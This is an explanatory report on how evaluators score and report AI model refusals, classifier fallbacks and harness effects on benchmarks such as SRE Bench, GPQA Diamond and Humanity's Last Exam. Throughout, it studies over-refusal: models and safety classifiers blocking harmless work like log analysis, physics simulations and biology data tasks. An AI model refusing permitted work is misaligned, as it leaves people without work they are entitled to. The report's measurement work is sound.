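Model A leads by almost seven points on answered-only scores, but by less than four on the tasks both models answered. The lead shrinks because the shared tasks exclude 35 that Model A refused and Model B attempted, most of which were too hard for Model B. Model B leads on the strict scores. A team that wants the most work done without a fallback should choose Model B, although Model A's answers are somewhat better when it gives them. The bounds overlap, so we can't tell from this test which model would be better if neither refused.

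Even the smaller lead may be due to chance. Suppose only Model A solved 20 of the 155 shared tasks and only Model B solved 14. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

The shared items are also biased, because they exclude everything that either model refused. In a security evaluation, they will tend to be the milder items, so the strict scores should be reported alongside them. The problem grows with the number of models. If an evaluator compares ten models on the items that all ten answered, the model with the most refusals largely determines which items are left. With Fable 5.1 in the group, SRE Bench would shrink from 262 tasks to at most 67. Comparing models two at a time keeps more of the test.

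### Which score should count

Evaluators disagree about which score to put first. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a choice between a "pure" evaluation, meant to measure Fable 5 without any influence from Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks.

One objection to strict scoring is that it penalizes safety filters. A developer that blocks exploit requests loses points on every exploit task, whereas GLM 5.3, which refused nothing in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, would lose no points for refusing. If buyers choose by strict scores, developers have a reason to loosen their filters, including the parts that stop real attacks.

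The usual reply is that customers can only use the model they are given. In paddo's view, Fable 5.1's launch score is that of "the model you are allowed", not the model's own. A company that pays for Fable 5.1 to diagnose server faults gets no benefit from an ability that the classifier blocks. On this view, a strict score records one drawback of the safety policy and is not a verdict on the policy itself.

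The reply is convincing for tasks that the developer's own policy allows. Blocking a physics simulation has no safety benefit, so scoring the block as zero doesn't penalize useful safety behavior. The objection is stronger for tasks that the developer blocks on purpose. A zero on an exploit task may mean that the filter worked, and adding it to zeros for wrong answers mixes successful blocks with model errors.

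The evaluator can distinguish the two by deciding before the run which tasks a developer could reasonably refuse, and scoring those tasks separately for every model. Removing tasks because a model refused them would produce the answered-only score again, and a model with an overactive filter would benefit most. With a list fixed in advance, a model still loses points for blocking harmless log analysis but not for declining to write an exploit.

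A score taken with the filters on, whether strict or blended, can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time. This happened quickly in Mercor's results, where the observability score fell by 19 points within weeks of the original release. An unfiltered score would be steadier, but it would measure a model that most customers can't use.

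The argument about what customers use doesn't always favour the strict score either. The blended score is closer to what people get in Anthropic's own apps, which pass blocked requests to an Opus model, while an API developer who hasn't set up a fallback gets the strict score. On GPQA Diamond, with the same model, the app user would get 93% of the answers right and the API developer would get 56%.

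## Reporting refusal rates so that others can use them

Readers can choose among the strict, answered-only and blended scores only if the evaluator publishes the counts behind them and explains how the run was done. Most of these details take no extra work to collect, because the evaluator needs them anyway to check the run.

### A filled-in report

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 benign security tasks, with a second model as the fallback. The first table describes the run, and the second breaks down the refusals. (The models and numbers are invented.)

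| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Model A, version of 3 November 2026, ordinary API account |
| Filters and fallback | Provider's default filters; Model B as fallback |
| Harness | Name and version, with the system prompt attached |
| Test dates | 10–11 November 2026 |
| Policy on what counts as benign | Evaluator's own, attached |
| Unit | Task, run once |
| Tasks sent | 400 |
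| Answered by Model A alone | 352, of which it solved 264 |
| Fallback-assisted | 26, of which 13 ended in a solution |
| Refused, with no answer from either model | 14 |
| Errors and timeouts | 8 |
| Model A's refusal rate | 40 of 400, or 10.0% (95% interval 7.4% to 13.3%) |
| Method for finding refusals in prose | Model judge; a person then read every flagged reply and 100 others |
| Headline score, chosen before the run | Strict, 66.0% |
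| Other scores | Blended, 69.3%; answered-only, 75.0% |

| Topic | Sent | Blocked by a classifier | Refused in prose | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 150 | 8 | 1 | 6.0% |
| Malware analysis | 100 | 22 | 3 | 25.0% |
| Log analysis | 150 | 4 | 2 | 4.0% |
| All | 400 | 34 | 6 | 10.0% |

The outcomes add up to 400, so readers can see that no task is missing. Readers who prefer a different headline score can use the counts of solved tasks to check its arithmetic. Because it is tempting to pick the 75% after seeing the results, the evaluator should choose the headline score before the run.

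Errors and timeouts should be reported separately from refusals. Endor Labs reported that Fable 5 made no safety refusals on its 200 coding tasks, but timed out more often than any other combination of model and harness the company had tested. The model might have refused later in a run that timed out, so a count of zero refusals is weaker evidence when many runs ended early.

The breakdown by topic lets readers apply the result to their own work. A team that handles 300 malware samples and 100 logs a week should expect about 79 refusals, or 20%, although the overall rate in the test was 10%. The breakdown by kind of refusal helps them choose a remedy, since server-side fallback would not fix the six refusals in prose.

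If possible, the evaluator should also publish a file with one row per attempt and a reason for each missing answer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out standard reasons in Inspect, including "refusal", "no_response" for an empty reply and "grader_failed" for a grader that gave no usable verdict. If two evaluators use these reasons, others can combine their files without guessing why an answer is missing.

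The rows have to come from the individual attempts, because Inspect's default averaging hides some of the gaps. It turns a "no answer" label into a zero before calculating the score. If a task has one correct attempt and one attempt with no verdict from the grader, the average is 1.0 and Inspect counts the task as scored, so the summary shows a solved task and no missing grades.

### How two evaluators reported Claude Fable 5

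Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June 2026 and gave it 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. It clearly labelled the score as blended and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. It also published fallback rates of about 8% across the index, 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam and its own AA-Omniscience knowledge test, and 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Someone who wants help with spreadsheets can see that the 8% rate probably doesn't apply to them.

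The announcement did not include a strict score, which leaves readers with a nine-point range on Humanity's Last Exam.

Vals AI disclosed less in its launch-day note of 9 June. It stated that it had used Opus 4.8 as a fallback and named the four benchmarks this mainly affected, but gave no rates. In the same note, it announced first places for Fable 5 on three of those four: Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU. Vals AI later published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though the GPQA Diamond score fell by 38 points.

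By September the two evaluators had diverged in how they reported fallbacks. On the day Fable 5.1 came out, Vals AI published blended and strict scores for five results, and the number of fallback-assisted tasks for two of them. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its unit to output tokens and reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of them.

The change from 8% to 4% is not necessarily a halving, because the first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens. Suppose a test has 100 short questions with answers of 1,000 tokens each and 100 agent tasks with 50,000 tokens each. If ten of the short questions go to a fallback model, that is 5% of tasks but only 0.2% of tokens. If ten agent tasks do, it is still 5% of tasks but almost 10% of tokens. Converting between the two units requires the number of tokens in each task.

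The label became less specific too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels the model "Default Fallback", the name of a setting whose model can change. The September announcement explains that the setting used Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, but someone reading only the comparison page wouldn't know that.

#### No general rule yet

Neither evaluator seems to have made these practices a general policy. Vals AI's *Methodology*, in a copy from 17 November 2026, covers private test sets, costs and error bars in detail but contains no rule for refusals or fallbacks. This matters because the company's list of scores for Fable 5.1 apparently mixes blended and strict results. The list's 22.90% and 55.29% match the blended results for SRE Bench and Legal Research Bench, but its 5.83% matches the strict result for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

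The error bars don't reflect how fallback-assisted tasks are counted, because Vals AI calculates them from the variation between tasks or between repeated runs. The SRE Bench score of 22.90% has a margin of 2.60 points, but counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowers the score by more than 12 points.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has general rules for failed API calls but none for fallback answers. The harness retries a failed call up to 30 times. If every available API blocks a question, the model's score may suffer, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. Taken literally, the retry rule could give OpenAI's models up to 30 more attempts at a blocked question, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards return an error. Claude would get no retries after a refusal, because the refusal arrives as a successful response.

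Tests in the same index also score missing answers differently. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, a missing attempt scores zero. On AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer loses points but an abstention doesn't, so a refusal that the grader records as "not attempted" would score better than a wrong answer. Readers therefore can't tell from a single refusal rate for the whole index how much the refusals affected the score.

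### Why the date matters

Fable 5 came back on 1 July 2026 with a stricter cyber classifier (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). As paddo recounts, the weights were the same, but the classifier was passing some of the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Many users thought the model itself had become less intelligent.

Evaluators who tested both releases got very different results. The coding benchmark BridgeBench scored every fallback as zero. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* describes a setup in which Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. On Arena, people compare models' answers and vote for the better one.

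| Test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeBench, debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 |
| Mercor's APEX-SWE, software engineering | about 65% | 54.8% |
| Mercor's APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |
| Arena, human votes | Almost no change between releases | |

These results are consistent with one another. The score fell furthest on BridgeBench because it gave no credit for anything Opus 4.8 solved. Arena's voters presumably ask about many subjects that a cyber classifier doesn't flag. The flat result on APEX-Agents is a useful control, since a weaker model would probably have done worse there too.

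Almost all of the loss on APEX-SWE came from observability tasks, where the score fell by 19 points. Mercor writes that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which sounds like a loss of ability, but attributes the overall decline to the classifier in the same article. The article gives no fallback rate, but we can estimate it roughly from earlier results. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on these tasks in June. If Opus 4.8 succeeded at its usual rate on the tasks passed to it, the new classifier must have diverted about three quarters of the observability tasks to lower the score by 19 points.

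Vals AI later recorded fallbacks on 74% of tasks for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench. That benchmark appears to cover similar work, so the estimate is at least plausible. It would be too high if Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over a half-finished task. Reporting the number of diverted tasks would make the estimate unnecessary.

Mercor's article also shows why a count needs a stated unit. It gives the re-release's APEX-Agents score as 43.3%, but reports 243 of 480 tasks solved, which is 50.6%. Both can be right if the count includes any task solved in at least one of several attempts, but readers have to work that out.

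Anthropic changed the filters again on 7 August, relaxing Fable 5's biology safeguards, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Refusal rates from June, July and late August therefore come from three different filter settings under the same model name.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the filters. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam in June, then cited 55.5% in September. The relaxed biology filter may have helped, because many of the June fallbacks were on science questions. But in August, Artificial Analysis had also replaced the model that grades this test. The September announcement doesn't give a new fallback rate for Fable 5, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

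A report should give the versions of the benchmark and grader, and the test dates. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index in September, but the later comparison page lists it at 53, presumably because Artificial Analysis replaced several of the component tests in between.

Evaluators with early access should also record whether the filters they tested were the ones that shipped, because a developer may still be adjusting them before release. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before release.

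### Why the harness matters

LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks in two agent harnesses, Pi and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. On SpatialBench-Verified, LatchBio recorded refusals 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. The refusal rate was higher with Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested in both harnesses.

A difference this large can change a model's apparent ability. If Fable 5.1 solved 60% of the tasks it answered with each harness, its strict score would be about 30% with Pi and 50% with Claude Code.

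LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the harness determines what text the classifier receives, including the system prompt and however much raw data each command prints. In 40% of the refusals that came partway through an analysis, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in cells. A harness that prints more of such a file may trigger the classifier more often.

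The counting method could also explain the gap between the harnesses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5 launched, Claude Code automatically passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. If it still did this for Fable 5.1, a count based only on the answers would have missed refusals in Claude Code. LatchBio doesn't explain in its article how it treated these switches, so the true gap may be smaller than 32 points.

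The pattern was reversed with the older Claude Opus 5, which had more refusals in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's refusal rate.

Even when all models run in the same harness, the choice of harness can favour one of them on refusals. A comparison of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would favour Opus 5 in Pi and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Vals AI's *Methodology* recommends a fixed harness so that differences in scores reflect the model, and that works for many purposes. Where refusals are common, though, it is worth running a sample of tasks in a second harness and publishing both rates. If the budget doesn't allow that, the evaluator should use the harness most readers will use and name it beside the refusal rate.

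### What developers disclose

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model before release. Outsiders have begun to assess these cards as well as the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent they are and how easily others can verify their contents.

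Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports a 20.9% refusal rate on Terminal-Bench and a 0.01% rate on benign prompts. The Terminal-Bench figure is more useful to most readers because it comes from a named benchmark with a known number of tasks. Digital Applied (2026) points out that the card takes competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications. Anthropic did not rerun those models, so readers can't assume every score in the comparison treats refusals the same way.

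A report should also cite the version of a document, because figures can be corrected after publication. On 11 June, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and listed the change at the front. Mythos 5 is the version without Fable's classifiers, so anyone who copied one of those figures before the correction could have recorded the wrong filter setting. xAI's card for Grok 4.6 gives refusal rates on benign security requests for several companies' models, which is rare and helpful, but it doesn't give the number of requests behind those rates.

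Anthropic's side-by-side scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show roughly how much the stricter filters lower a benchmark score, but they can't replace a refusal rate. The gap between the scores would be small if the filters rarely intervened, or if they often intervened on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", so it may still refuse some tasks, in which case the gap would understate the filters' full effect.

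#### Falls without a base rate

Anthropic's most recent figures on blocking are relative. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. A team that summarises 200 vulnerability reports a night can't work out from these figures how many summaries it will lose. If Fable 5.1 refused 20 of the reports, a 60% fall leaves 8 blanks. If it refused 2, the fall leaves about 1. With 8 blanks a night, the team would still need someone to deal with them every morning, but it might hardly notice a drop from 2 to 1.

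If cybersecurity and biology accounted for all the blocks, the three percentages, including the overall fall of 55%, imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Because the percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

The figures also combine correct blocks with mistaken ones. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 cybersecurity requests, of which 20 were attacks and 80 were harmless. A 60% fall leaves 40 blocks. If the new filter still stops all 20 attacks, false alarms have dropped from 80 to 20, a fall of 75%. If it misses 10 attacks, 30 false alarms remain. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones, which supports the first case, but the block figures alone are consistent with both cases.

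Anthropic measured the falls in its chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, so they may not hold for a script that sends vulnerability reports through the API. They also can't be combined with August's 85% fall in biology fallbacks, because that figure compares two settings of Fable 5, and no published figure compares the later setting with Fable 5.1.

A developer could fix most of this by publishing how many benign security requests it tested and how many each version blocked. Until then, a team can find its own base rate by sending the same random sample of past reports to both versions on the same day. If 5.1 refuses 12 of 200 and 5.2 refuses 5, refusals have fallen by about 58%, and the team can expect roughly five blanks a night.
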